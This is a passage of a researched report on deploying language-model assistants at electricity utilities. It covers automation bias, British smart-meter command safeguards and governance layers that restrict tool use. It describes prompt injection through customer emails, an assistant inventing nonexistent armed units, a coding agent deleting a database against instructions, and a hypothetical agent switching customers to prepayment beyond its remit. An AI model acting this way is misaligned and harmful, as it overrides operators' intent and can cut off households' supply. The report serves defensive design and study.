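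The nearest test of a language model in a monitoring job comes from military simulation. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of a simulation company, none with military experience, to protect a simulated site from intruders and other threats. The assistant suggested the next step and answered questions. With the assistant, participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at it and about 25% less time watching the site. When fourteen threats arrived within ten minutes, they investigated 67.1% of them with the assistant and 83.6% without it. The share they resolved hardly changed, and their reported workload did not fall. Most of the advice looked credible to the researchers, so the distraction did harm even when the advice was sound. The assistant also told one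 participant that additional armed units were available when there were none.

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) found a more favourable result with a different kind of AI. They had 47 engineering students run a simulated chemical plant, about half of them with a tool that recommended actions. Students with the tool reacted faster, followed procedures more accurately and reported less workload, though the final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. Students with the tool also opened fewer of the plant's screens. Their situational awareness rose according to the paper's abstract but fell according to its detailed results. The researchers treated the tool's advice as ideal, so this experiment didn't test wrong advice either.

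The best evidence on whether people notice wrong advice from a language model comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 skin doctors answer questions alone, then see an assistant's answer with its cited sources, and then decide whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

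In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The doctors judged the sources themselves, so some of the gap may be because some wrong answers were more plausible than others. Still, an operator could easily make the same mistake by trusting a summary that cites a real operating procedure but misstates it.

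Specialists resist wrong advice better in some settings. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI support to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in about 7% of 560 assessments, and corrected an error after good advice in about 5%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker or absent when specialists did tasks from their own work, and five of the nine studies used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. An experienced control-room engineer is probably harder to mislead than those workers were, though the skin doctors were specialists too.

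### The case that assistants prevent errors

Operators also make mistakes when they are overloaded. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States has about 140 main and backup transmission control centres, which handle data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. During an alarm flood, nobody reads every alarm properly. An assistant that picks out the ten that matter could prevent more errors than it introduces, even if it sometimes picks the wrong ones. The skin doctors' results support this, since the doctors corrected nearly five answers for each one they spoiled.

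In the 2003 blackout, an assistant could have helped or misled FirstEnergy's operators, depending on which data it used. The control system continued to collect valid measurements after the alarms stopped. An assistant reading those measurements could have reported that a line was out of service and that AEP's call was right, but one summarising the alarm log would have found no entries after 14:14 and might have reported that nothing was wrong.

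The argument from overload is strongest when users have time to compare the advice with their own view, as the doctors did. It is weaker in an emergency, when the assistant is another thing to watch. Participants in Price and colleagues' study did worst with the assistant when they were busiest. However, they were beginners using an unpolished screen, and trained operators with a better design might benefit.

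### One believed error a day

Suppose an assistant writes 200 summaries a day for a utility's staff, and 1% of them contain a false statement. That makes two wrong summaries a day. If staff catch half, they believe one a day, or 365 a year. In general:

*believed errors* = *summaries* × *error rate* × (1 − *share caught*)

These numbers are illustrative, but assuming that people catch half the mistakes isn't especially pessimistic. The skin doctors kept their right answer in 64.6% of the cases where the assistant was wrong, and they had worked out an answer before seeing its advice. A clerk who asks what a home used last week has no answer of their own to compare with the assistant's.

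A more accurate assistant may also make its users less watchful. Suppose the error rate falls to 0.1%, so that staff encounter a mistake only once in five days, and they now catch one in ten. They believe 200 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.18 errors a day, or one every five or six days. The assistant has become ten times more accurate, but the number of errors staff believe has fallen by a factor of less than six. This is still an improvement, and would be even if staff stopped checking altogether, but the remaining errors would reach people who are out of practice at spotting them.

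The formula treats all errors alike. Most would probably be as harmless as a slightly wrong daily average, but one false statement about which lines are in service could matter more than all the other errors that year.

### What a reviewer needs

The usual remedy is to have a person decide whether to accept what the assistant proposes. Software can enforce this approval step, and official guidance recommends human oversight, but a person's approval adds little if they can't judge the proposal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that advice from software can weaken people's judgement even when they keep the formal authority to decide. In medical trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews, doctors working with GPT-4 did not reliably do better than GPT-4 alone. In another experiment, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual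 explanations did not remove the effect.

Reviewers need enough time to check. At three minutes each, 200 summaries take ten hours, which is longer than many working days. At 30 seconds each, they take an hour and 40 minutes, but that is barely enough time to read each summary and not enough to open the data behind it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure made the errors from following wrong advice larger, though experts did not follow wrong advice more often. A utility that can't check everything could reserve full checks for statements that would lead to switching, disconnection or a large bill.

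They also need a way to see the raw data without going through the assistant. Another episode from the day of the blackout shows why. MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, used a program to estimate the state of the grid. The program couldn't find a solution because its model showed a failed line as working. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but a MISO operator wrongly said it was in service. The engineer kept trying with the wrong status until about 15:29. Then the operator phoned PJM, the neighbouring coordinator responsible for the line, and learned that it was out. After the status was corrected, the program found a solution.

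A link chosen by the assistant only partly replaces such a check, as the doctors' trouble with citations suggests. Reviewers would do better to look at the readings, or form their own view, before they see the assistant's conclusion. They may also need a record of which data the assistant used. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used or why it acted as it did.

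Practice without the assistant matters because staff have to take over when it fails. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, operators who know that their alarms have failed can still run the grid, but only by repeatedly scanning many separate displays by hand. A team that has relied on summaries for two years may be slow at this. How slow is unknown, because the experiments above tested people over minutes or days and couldn't measure lasting loss of skill. Regular shifts without the assistant would maintain this skill. Training sessions with planted errors would also let the utility measure what share of mistakes staff catch, instead of guessing.

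Reviewers need to be free to reject the assistant's suggestions. If rejecting a suggestion requires a written explanation and accepting it takes one click, a tired reviewer will tend to accept. The same happens if managers count how many items each person clears in an hour. GridOptions avoids some of this pressure by showing operators several plans with the evidence for and against each, so they have to choose. A reviewer who rejects every plan still needs a workable alternative, which in a control room means the existing procedures and enough staff to follow them.

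### Customers

Household customers have few ways to check an assistant's answers. The bill, the app and the assistant usually draw on the same stored readings, so an error in those readings can appear in all three. A customer can check total use by reading the meter on two days and subtracting, but this does not check the evening peak or the cost under another tariff. A customer given an inflated estimate of savings, like the one in Jung's tests, might need several bills to discover the error, and might attribute the missing savings to the weather.

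Customers don't believe everything an AI system tells them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and found that one group followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. General suspicion doesn't help households tell correct figures from wrong ones, so some may lose money by ignoring a sound suggestion to change tariff.

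A customer who doubts the assistant's answer can phone the utility, but the clerk may ask the same assistant. A chart of the half-hourly readings, with gaps and estimates marked, would let them both check the answer.

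## How could an assistant take an action nobody authorised?

An assistant that can send commands through the metering software can cut off a home's supply by mistake before anyone has looked at the readings.

An action is authorised if somebody entitled to order it did order it, for that meter or piece of equipment and at that time. An assistant can therefore act without authority even when its credentials are valid and it has permission to use the tool. This can happen without any disobedience if the model is wrong about what a person wanted or which meters they meant.

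### The actions within reach

The actions an assistant can take depend on which systems the utility connects it to. A British energy supplier can send most metering commands itself, while network companies control switching and limits on solar export.

| Action | Who a mistake harms | Can the utility undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting supply | The household, above all anyone who relies on medical equipment | Supply can return within minutes, but not harm done meanwhile |
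| Reconnecting supply | Someone working on the wiring, or a home where an appliance was left on | The supply can go off again; an injury or fire is permanent |
| Limiting load | Homes with electric heating or cooking, which may lose power above the limit | Yes, by removing the limit |
| Switching payment mode | Households that can't keep a prepayment meter in credit | Yes, though not any time spent without power |
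| Updating firmware (the meter's built-in software) | Every customer whose meter receives a faulty version | Often remotely, otherwise by visiting each meter |
| Changing solar export limits | Owners who lose income, or neighbours whose voltage rises | The setting, but not the lost generation |
| Issuing switching orders | Crews near equipment that becomes live, and customers who lose supply | The switch position, but not an injury |
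| Issuing work orders | Customers who wait while a crew goes to the wrong place | Usually, if someone notices before the crew leaves |

Some of these actions can lead to others. A household on a credit meter pays after using energy, but a prepayment meter can cut the supply when the balance runs out. If an assistant wrongly switches a customer to prepayment on Monday, the home could be without power on Thursday although nobody sent a disconnection command. Blocking only the disconnection tool would not prevent this.

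Gas needs extra care because a cooker left on when the supply stopped would leak gas when the supply returned. British gas meters therefore need somebody in the home to complete a remote reconnection. Most smart water meters have no valve, so an assistant could misreport water use but couldn't turn the water off.

A faulty firmware update could take the longest to repair. If 10,000 meters lost their communications and one engineer could visit ten a day, the visits would take 1,000 working days. A wrong switching order could do the most harm to a single person. Switching orders list the steps for isolating a line so that a crew can work on it, and a wrong step could make the line live again. Crews also use locks, earthing cables and their own voltage tests, so a wrong order alone would not normally kill anyone.

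### How a request becomes the wrong command

Suppose a landlord is renovating Mill Court, a block of 12 empty flats, and asks the supplier to switch off the electricity. A clerk passes the request to the assistant.

The assistant may misread a request. "Take Mill Court off until March" could mean disconnecting its supply or removing it from the monthly billing run. The assistant could also treat a question such as "what happens if we cut off flat 7?" as a command. Similarly, the early version of Grid-Mind filled in missing details with default values and ran the simulation. A mistaken simulation wastes a little computing time, but a disconnection tool used in the same way would cut off somebody's electricity.

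The assistant may also understand the action but choose the wrong target. There may be two buildings called Mill Court, or the database may still list a meter under a flat it was removed from last year. Choi and colleagues found that the same line or transformer can have different names in different grid models, so an assistant in a control room could apply a correct switching step to the wrong line.

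An assistant with broader permissions than the clerk using it can carry out a mistaken action that the clerk could not. Developers often connect an assistant through one shared account with every right its users might need, because this is simpler than copying each employee's rights. The clerk may not be allowed to disconnect anyone, but the metering software identifies only the shared account and accepts the command. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights acts for somebody with narrow ones. The software around the assistant matters a good deal here. In one experiment, removing a layer of it led to unapproved actions.

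An assistant may also take an unauthorised action to finish a long task. Suppose a manager asks it to clear 400 overdue accounts by Friday. It checks balances, drafts letters and sets up payment plans, but some customers don't reply. The assistant also has a tool for switching payment mode, and switching those customers would let it mark their accounts as resolved. The manager never asked for that, but didn't rule it out either.

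Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn that an agent's errors can accumulate over repeated steps and that some of its actions may be irreversible. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting 20 steps right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The real figure could be higher because a good agent detects some of its errors, or lower because one false assumption early on can make all the later steps wrong. Al-Refai and colleagues add that in systems with several agents, a small error in one agent's output can spread to the others.

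A person's approval would catch some of these errors, but people approve by habit. A clerk who has accepted forty correct proposals that morning will probably not study the next one. The wording of a proposal can also mislead. If the screen shows "Disconnect the vacant flats at Mill Court?", the clerk may say yes without knowing that the attached list contains a thousand meters. If only 12 of them belong to those flats, the clerk has not authorised the other 988 disconnections, even though they appear approved.

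An outsider can deliberately cause an unauthorised action through prompt injection, in which text in the data a model reads has the effect of an instruction. A language model receives its instructions, the user's question and the retrieved data as one stream of text, and it can fail to tell them apart. Much of a utility's data comes from outside, including customers' emails, contractors' notes and the comments on outage requests that CAISO's agents read. A read-only assistant that followed instructions in such text might give a false report or reveal another customer's data, and one that can take actions might change a meter.

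A colleague's old note that says "disconnect after 1 June" could have the same effect as hostile text if the assistant finds it while answering a question about the account. Developers train models to resist instructions in data, with some success, but a utility can't assume the training will always work.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. Both warnings concern outsiders using AI to break in rather than a utility's own assistant exceeding its authority, but a poorly protected assistant would give such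 attackers another way in.

### Twelve meters or 120,000

Suppose the assistant looks up the code for Mill Court, gets no result, and sends the disconnection request with that field blank. Many programs treat a blank filter as no restriction, so a command meant for 12 meters could match all 120,000 that the supplier serves in the region.

A British home uses about 0.3 kW on average over the year, but 1 kW is reasonable for a cold evening. At that rate the lost demand is

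120,000 × 1 kW = 120,000 kW = 120 megawatts (MW).

Generators are now producing 120 MW more than customers are using, and the surplus speeds up the spinning machines on the grid. This raises the frequency of the alternating current, which in Britain is normally close to 50 hertz. The initial rate of change is roughly

*rate* = *f* × *P* ÷ (2 × *E*)

where *f* is the normal frequency, *P* the sudden imbalance and *E* the energy stored in the spinning machines. With 120,000 megajoules stored, a fairly low value for Britain, the frequency rises by 50 × 120 ÷ 240,000 = 0.025 hertz per second. It would take eight seconds to drift 0.2 hertz, the usual operating margin, even if nothing responded. Large batteries begin to correct such a deviation within about a second.

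Under its planning standard, the British grid is designed to survive the sudden loss of up to 1,800 MW of generation, 15 times the demand lost here. Losing generation lowers the grid's frequency, whereas losing demand raises it, so a closer comparison is the failure of an undersea cable that is exporting power. Britain's largest cables carry 1,400 MW, nearly 12 times the demand lost here. To match that, a mistaken command would have to disconnect 1.4 million homes using 1 kW each. The largest British suppliers have several million customers, so a single company could conceivably disconnect that many.

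A mistaken batch of commands could switch thousands of homes off at the same moment, because a request to a British meter can specify when the meter should act. Without a set time, the commands might take effect gradually. If the network delivered them evenly over an hour, demand would fall by only 2 MW a minute, which generators could easily follow.

On a small island grid with 300 MW of demand, losing 120 MW of it, or two-fifths, could well cause a general blackout. Even on a large grid, a sudden loss of demand concentrated in one city could push up the local voltage.

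Cutting off 120,000 homes could endanger people even if the national grid stayed stable. If one home in 200 relied on powered medical equipment, people in 600 of these homes would be in immediate danger. Reconnecting every home at once could also cause trouble, because heaters and fridges that had been off for hours would all start together. At 2 kW per home, they would draw 240 MW, so engineers would want to restore the homes in groups.

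### The checks on a British meter command

Smart metering in Great Britain already has protections against unauthorised commands, though its designers did not have language models in mind. The Data Communications Company (DCC) runs the network that carries messages between energy companies and meters. A rulebook called the Smart Energy Code sets out the duties of the DCC and the companies that use it. Other countries have different arrangements, and North America has separate access rules for grid control systems.

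Companies hold the right of access. A company acting as a gas supplier, for example, must have a gas supply licence, according to the Smart Energy Code Company, which publishes the code. Companies must also pass an independent security assessment before they use the system, and another every year. The Smart Energy Code Company (2024) describes the aim as "no single point of vulnerability".

The strictest checks apply to critical commands. For first-generation meters, DCC's *SEC Appendix AM* defines these as instructions that could affect the energy supply or the security of a device, except those that add credit. For newer meters, technical specifications identify which commands are critical. The steps below apply to a critical command, such as a disconnection, for a newer meter and come mainly from the Smart Energy Code Company's *Service Request Processing Document*.

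1. The supplier's software sends a request to the DCC. The DCC checks its format, the supplier's role and the digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.
2. The DCC translates the request into the meter's own command format and returns the result to the supplier. Nothing has gone to the meter yet.
3. The supplier checks that the translation is "substantively identical" to its request, and then signs it. If the command could affect how much gas or electricity a customer receives, the supplier must also confirm that it intends the command to run. DCC's *Definitions and Interpretation* calls this a Supply Sensitive Check.
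4. The DCC checks the signed command, again including its format, the sender's role and the signature.
5. The DCC counts the command against limits on volume and quarantines it if it exceeds one.
6. If the command passes, the DCC adds its own authentication code and sends it. The meter stores the credentials of the companies allowed to control it, and the Smart Energy Code Company describes how it uses them to verify the commands it receives.

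Because of step 2, neither side can easily act alone. The DCC can't disconnect a home on its own because it lacks the supplier's key. Someone who stole the supplier's key would still need the DCC to accept and send the command.

First-generation meters have a shorter procedure. The DCC checks the request, adds its own signature and passes it to a service provider, which repeats most of the checks. The request doesn't return to the supplier for comparison and a second signature.

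Firmware has separate protections. Before requesting an update, the supplier must confirm the manufacturer's signature on the file and calculate the file's hash, a short value that changes if the file does. The DCC then compares the hash with the entry for that type of device on a central list of approved products. Only equipment certified by the National Cyber Security Centre can be listed, according to the Smart Energy Code Company.

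### How the volume limits work

The limit on volume is the most important protection for the 120,000 meters. Under the Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, each supplier sets its own limits for each type of command, over a period between one minute and 30 days. The supplier sends them in a file signed with a key issued to an authorised member of staff. If a limit looks inconsistent with the DCC's guidance, the DCC phones a senior person at the supplier, but still applies the limit if that person confirms it.

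If a supplier sets no limit for a type of critical command, the limit defaults to zero per 24 hours, so the DCC quarantines every one. Non-critical commands have no supplier limit by default.

Suppose the supplier in the example has set a limit of 500 disconnections a day and has sent none so far. The DCC sends the first 500 of the mistaken commands and quarantines the other 119,500. At 1 kW per home, the grid loses 0.5 MW of demand instead of 120 MW. But 500 homes still lose power, and they would include the 12 at Mill Court only by luck.

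The supplier then has 120 hours to review the held commands and tell the DCC which to release or delete. If it does nothing, the DCC archives them and deletes them 30 days later. To release them, the supplier must sign another file, which a hurried employee might do if the assistant reported that the limit had blocked a routine job.

The DCC also sets its own limits, which a supplier can't raise. Some cap the total number of commands of one type from all companies, and others restrict the values inside a command. If a batch of commands exceeds a limit, the DCC investigates and can insist that the supplier delete the batch. But a cap on the national total has to allow for the commands all companies normally send, so a mistake at one small supplier might not push the total over it.

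The limits could also slow the repair. Reconnecting a home affects its supply too, so suppliers need a limit for reconnections. If 5,000 homes lost power and the supplier's reconnection limit was 500 a day, the DCC would quarantine most of the commands meant to restore them. The DCC has up to 24 hours to act on a release file, and the same time for an urgent request to raise a limit. The Smart Energy Code Company's *MP265 'Implementing ADT changes in response to a Security Incident'* proposes letting the code's security committee authorise temporary limits to help recovery. The draft covers security incidents, and it isn't obvious that a mistake by an assistant would qualify.

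### If the assistant uses the supplier's own credentials

These protections mainly verify that a command comes from the right supplier. An assistant inside the supplier's systems may be able to send genuine requests, which would pass most of the checks even if they were mistakes. The table applies to an assistant that can send requests in the supplier's name.

| Protection | A mistake it would stop | A mistake it would let through |
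|---|---|---|
| Check of the company's role | A type of command that the company may not send | A permitted command that no one ordered |
| Comparison of the translation with the request | An error that arose in the translation | An error in the original request, since both versions contain it |
| Supply Sensitive Check | Any wrong disconnection, if the reviewer knows the true intention | Any, if the assistant or an automatic rule confirms its own request |
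| Supplier's signature | Any, if signing needs a separate decision | Any, if the software signs every request |
| Credentials stored in the meter | A command to another supplier's customer | A command to the wrong customer of the same supplier |
| Volume limit | Most of a very large batch | One wrong home, or a batch within the limit |
| Firmware fingerprint | An altered or unapproved file | An approved version sent to the wrong meters or at a bad time |

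Much therefore depends on how the supplier carries out the Supply Sensitive Check. The DCC doesn't check the reason for a disconnection, and it can't tell whether a customer has paid or a flat is empty. It defines the Supply Sensitive Check as one that the user carries out to confirm its intention, but "user" means the company, so the definition doesn't require a person to do it. The check could prevent both the 120,000-meter mistake and the disconnection of a single wrong flat if a clerk compares the list with the landlord's letter, but it prevents neither if a program confirms whatever the assistant sends.

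A supplier has a similar choice with the signing key. It could keep the key in a separate system that signs a disconnection only after a person has seen the number of meters and their addresses. Or it could let the assistant request signatures automatically, which would be faster but would remove much of the protection. In either case, the code's formal safeguards could look the same to an outsider.

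Volume limits are better at catching large mistakes than slow ones. An assistant that wrongly disconnected 400 homes a day would stay below a limit of 500 a day and reach 2,800 homes in a week, though complaints would probably expose the error sooner. The limits are also weaker for commands that suppliers legitimately send in bulk. A supplier that changes every customer's prices on one day needs a very high limit for tariff updates, so it could also send every customer a wrong tariff. The Smart Energy Code Company says the limits are meant to detect compromised systems, and an assistant's ordinary errors may look too much like normal work to be caught this way.

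### The public record

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to describe a utility's language-model assistant disconnecting customers, changing a meter or operating grid equipment without authority. This is weak evidence that such assistants are safe, because few utilities are known to have given one the authority to act, and those that have might record its mistakes as staff or software errors.

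The closest cases involve either an assistant or a utility, but not both. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live business database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent could still delete the database because his instruction did not restrict its access. In December 2015 intruders operated the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The breakers opened because the commands came through the companies' own control software.

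An assistant's mistake could also be hard to identify afterwards. The DCC would be unable to tell a disconnection that an assistant sent in error from one that a clerk ordered, because both would carry the supplier's valid signature. Only the supplier's records could show who, if anyone, had asked for the disconnection.

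## Which limits can be built around the model?

The surest way to stop an assistant from disconnecting a home by mistake is to give it no access to the software that sends disconnections. This limit works however the model behaves. Many assistants only answer questions, and a copy of the readings is enough for that. A utility that also wants the assistant to start actions needs ordinary software to check each request first.

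### A copy with no way back

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes such a separation for control rooms in its *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026. The control network's historian, its database of past measurements, copies its data one way to a second historian in a buffer zone between the control and office networks. Office software, including an assistant, can query the second historian but has no route to the first. CISA likewise recommends that the control network push data out and give outside software no standing access.

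An operator can enforce the direction of data flow in hardware with a data diode. A common type has a light source on one side and only a light sensor on the other, so nobody can reverse the flow by changing a setting. NCSC cautions that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. It doesn't stop wrong measurements from passing through.

The copy may also be out of date, so the assistant should give the time of its data with every answer. Someone has to take any suggestion back to the control room and enter it by hand, which is slow but gives them a chance to think about it.

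Metering needs a different separation, because the software that disconnects customers may be on the office network. The supplier can copy the readings into a reporting database each night and give the assistant an account that can only read that database. The assistant then can't disconnect a customer, even if it badly misunderstands a question.

### Whose permissions the assistant has

A utility can stop an assistant from exceeding the rights of the clerk who uses it by having the assistant pass on that clerk's identity with each request, instead of using a shared account. If the clerk may view 5,000 customer accounts in one district, the assistant can view only those 5,000 while working for that clerk.

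The software, rather than the model's instructions, has to restrict whose readings the model can retrieve. When a customer asks about "my usage", the software adds that customer's meter number to the query, and the model cannot change it. If text in an email leads the model to request a neighbour's readings, the database returns nothing.

NCSC says people should have only the permissions a task needs, and records should show which employee did what. CISA adds that logs should identify an AI system separately from people and other software. If the logs recorded both, a supplier could later show who asked for a disconnection and whether an assistant sent the command.

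### What half-hourly readings reveal

A monthly total reveals little about a household, but the 48 readings in a day can show when people get up, cook and go to bed. A week of low, regular use in August suggests they are on holiday.

*Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption* (Brilland, Matheron and colleagues, 2023) tested how well software can find such absences. The study used two years of half-hourly readings from 140 French homes and looked for periods of at least three days when a home was empty. The software found about 90% of the empty periods, and about 90% of the periods it marked as empty were correct. However, the researchers identified the empty periods by looking at the same electricity data, and they left out 24 homes that were too hard to judge. The software can therefore match a person reading the chart, but nobody checked whether the residents were away.

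Readings can also suggest what people do at home. The method in *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data* (2026) estimates each appliance's energy use from Irish half-hourly readings, though it works less well for households with unusual habits.

Removing names from the data gives limited protection. *Unique in the Smart Grid* (Voyez, Allard and colleagues, 2022) studied about 2.5 million homes with Enedis, the main French distribution company. On average, five consecutive half-hourly readings were unique to one home in more than 90% of cases. Someone who knew a home's electricity use for two and a half hours, perhaps from a leaked app account, could therefore find its whole record in a database without names. Rounding readings to the nearest 100 watts helped somewhat, but seven readings still singled out 40% of homes. Rounding to the nearest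 kilowatt left about 12,500 homes identifiable and made the data nearly useless, because most readings lay between 500 and 1,500 watts and so rounded to the same value.

Utilities have misused such data even without language models. For more than a decade, Sacramento's municipal utility and the police searched the readings of residents they had no reason to suspect for signs of cannabis growing. A California court ended the programme for breaking a state privacy law, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that represented the plaintiffs. With an assistant, any employee with broad access could start a similar search by typing a sentence. A utility could prevent that by limiting how many homes one query may cover, since a billing clerk rarely needs more than one home's data.

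### Sending the model less

Data minimisation means giving the model only the data it needs to answer a question. If a clerk asks how much electricity a home used on Tuesday, the database can add up the readings and send the model the total, the unit and a note that 44 of 48 readings arrived. The model doesn't need the individual readings or the customer's name and address. The software can also replace the account number with a temporary code and put the real number back in the reply.

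This often makes answers more accurate as well, as Jung's comparison of tools with raw readings showed.

CISA advises against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those that outside companies host. A utility can instead run an open-weight model, which its developer lets others download, on its own computers. Rojas and colleagues consider such models suitable for data that must not leave the utility's network. Running the model locally keeps meter readings from an outside company, but it doesn't limit which employees can see them. If the assistant logs every query and result, the log becomes a second database of private readings and needs its own access rules and deletion dates.

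Data minimisation makes some work harder. An analyst looking for electricity theft may not know which pattern to search for and may need thousands of full records. This work is probably better done with ordinary analysis software, or with a local model under separate permission, than with the assistant that clerks use every day.

### How a governance layer handles a question

A governance layer is useful when the assistant needs tools as well as a copy of the data. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built one around a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The twin has 46 lines and uses measurements from the grid operator and a European data platform. The assistant has nine tools, which can fetch data, describe the network, run simulations and start forecasts, but cannot operate real equipment.

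Suppose an operator asks when demand peaked yesterday, and then whether the grid would have withstood a failure of line 12 at that hour. The steps below follow the published design, but the figures are invented.

1. The model writes a request for the measurement tool, naming the total-load series and yesterday's date. The layer accepts only two kinds of output from the model, a tool request or a final answer, each in a fixed format.
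2. The layer checks that the tool is on its list of permitted tools and that the inputs are valid. It would reject an unknown tool, or a date such as 31 November, before anything ran.
3. The tool fetches the readings, and the layer reduces them to a few labelled facts. Fact F1 might be "highest total load, 7,200 megawatts at 20:00". The layer also counts the readings, and if fewer than half have arrived it reports the gap instead of an answer.
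4. The model writes a reply that refers to F1 without typing the figure. The layer inserts the value, unit and time. If the model types a number itself, the layer discards its text and shows a standard summary.
5. The layer adds a list of the results, with the tool and inputs that produced them.
6. For the second question, the model requests a simulation of losing line 12 at 20:00. This tool needs approval, so the layer holds the request and shows it to the operator.
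7. The operator approves it by clicking a button. The approval uses a token, a code that works once, expires after five minutes and is valid only for that user, conversation, tool and set of inputs. The layer then runs the simulation.

The token for line 12 does not work for line 13. Typing "the shift manager has approved this" has no effect, because approval requires the button. The layer also records every request, approval and result, and limits each request to five steps so that a model that keeps calling tools has to stop.

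The same checks could have prevented the largest mistake at Mill Court, where a blank field matched 120,000 meters. Requiring the field to be filled in would have blocked the request, and an approval tied to a list of 12 meter numbers could not have covered any others.

Each utility has to choose its own values for the five-step limit and the half-of-readings rule. The home with four missing readings still has 44, or 92% of a full day, so a threshold of half would let the assistant report 8.4 kWh. But a billing department might want a warning if even one reading is missing.

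### What the Greek test found

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, including routine questions, actions that need approval, malformed requests, missing data, failed services and 14 hostile or misleading inputs. The main model was Mistral-Nemo, a small open-weight model that runs on a single graphics card. It attempted each task five times, for 590 runs in total.

The model chose the right tool with the right main inputs in 96.5% of the runs where the test scored this, and it completed 93.7% of all tasks. No run broke the layer's four rules, which restrict the model to permitted tools, limit its number of steps, bar unapproved actions and bar figures that did not come from the tools. Hostile inputs led the model to request unpermitted tools 15 times, and the layer blocked each request.

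The researchers then ran the tasks three times with each of four models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Task success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1%, and again no run broke a rule. Only 180 runs needed an approval and only 796 ended in an answer, which limits how much the lack of violations shows about the rules on approvals and answers. Mistral-Nemo, the smallest model, did best, probably because the researchers had developed the instructions with it.

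They also ran the same model without the layer. All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without approval, and only 39.2% of the answers had figures that the data supported. The first result isn't surprising, because with the approval step gone, only the model itself could have stopped those runs. The second reflects several changes at once, because the model also lost the labelled facts, the summaries and the missing-data checks. Switching off one part at a time shows more clearly what each contributes.

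| Control switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| Check of inputs | 18 of 36 malformed requests ran |
| List of permitted tools | All 9 requests for other tools got past the layer, then failed because no such tools existed |
| Approval | All 45 actions that needed approval ran without it |
| Limit on steps | 33 of 78 runs took more than five steps, and one made 14 tool calls |
| Summaries and check of figures | 9 of 132 answers contained unsupported figures |

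The last row shows a much smaller problem than the 39.2% figure. Given a tool's raw output and a clear format, the model usually copied the figures correctly. But errors in 7% of answers would still be too many for a billing department.

The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. A full reply took about two seconds with one user, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model, so speed is no reason to leave out the checks.

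### Correct figures and wrong answers

None of the 32 clear failures in the main test broke a rule. In 11 of them, the model chose the wrong data or inputs. Five times it used a similar series, such as forecast generation instead of forecast demand, or solar power instead of wind. It chose the wrong day twice and the wrong hour three times, and once it fetched the wrong number of notifications. The layer copied every figure correctly, but an operator who asked about tomorrow's wind power could still receive the figure for solar.

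Because the reply names the series, the date and the tool, Mylonas and colleagues call a wrong reading "a checkable event rather than a silent one". That's fair, but it helps only if somebody reads those details, and the skin doctors who trusted wrong answers could also see the sources. The researchers plan to give the layer a list of easily confused series, so that it prompts the user to specify which one they mean. They also plan a trial to see whether operators catch such errors.

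In three failures involving approvals, the request named two lines, but the model proposed simulating the loss of only one. The layer checks that the approved action is the one the model proposed, but it can't check whether the proposal is what the operator wanted. Software played the operator in these tests, so they don't show whether a person would have noticed the missing line. A human clerk could approve disconnecting the wrong Mill Court without breaking any of the four rules.

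Three other replies correctly described data as unavailable, but the model had not checked, so the same reply could be false on another day. The layer can't catch this because it checks only numbers, not the rest of the model's wording. It would also miss an error in "demand stayed comfortably within limits".

Even a figure from the right tool can be inaccurate. The Greek twin divides the measured national demand equally among 20 points, although much of the real demand is around Athens, so its result for line 12 might differ a good deal from what the real line would carry. Wrong measurements can also cause the layer's checks to give wrong results.

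The researchers acknowledge that they tested a prototype on one network, with a fixed set of tasks. Many of the 118 tasks came from templates, so only 87 had distinct wording. They also assume that the layer is sound. Nobody tried to break into it, and a programming error in the approval step could remove the protection for every model. They suggest formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software follows its rules, as a next step.

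### Designs that check less, or check something else

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, is less strict. The system is separate from Shamseldein's Grid-Mind. Its instructions tell the model never to make up results and always to call a tool for numerical data. Software then checks whether each calculation reached a solution and whether generation matches demand. The paper describes no step that blocks an action until a person approves it. This did no harm because GridMind works on standard test networks with no real equipment attached.

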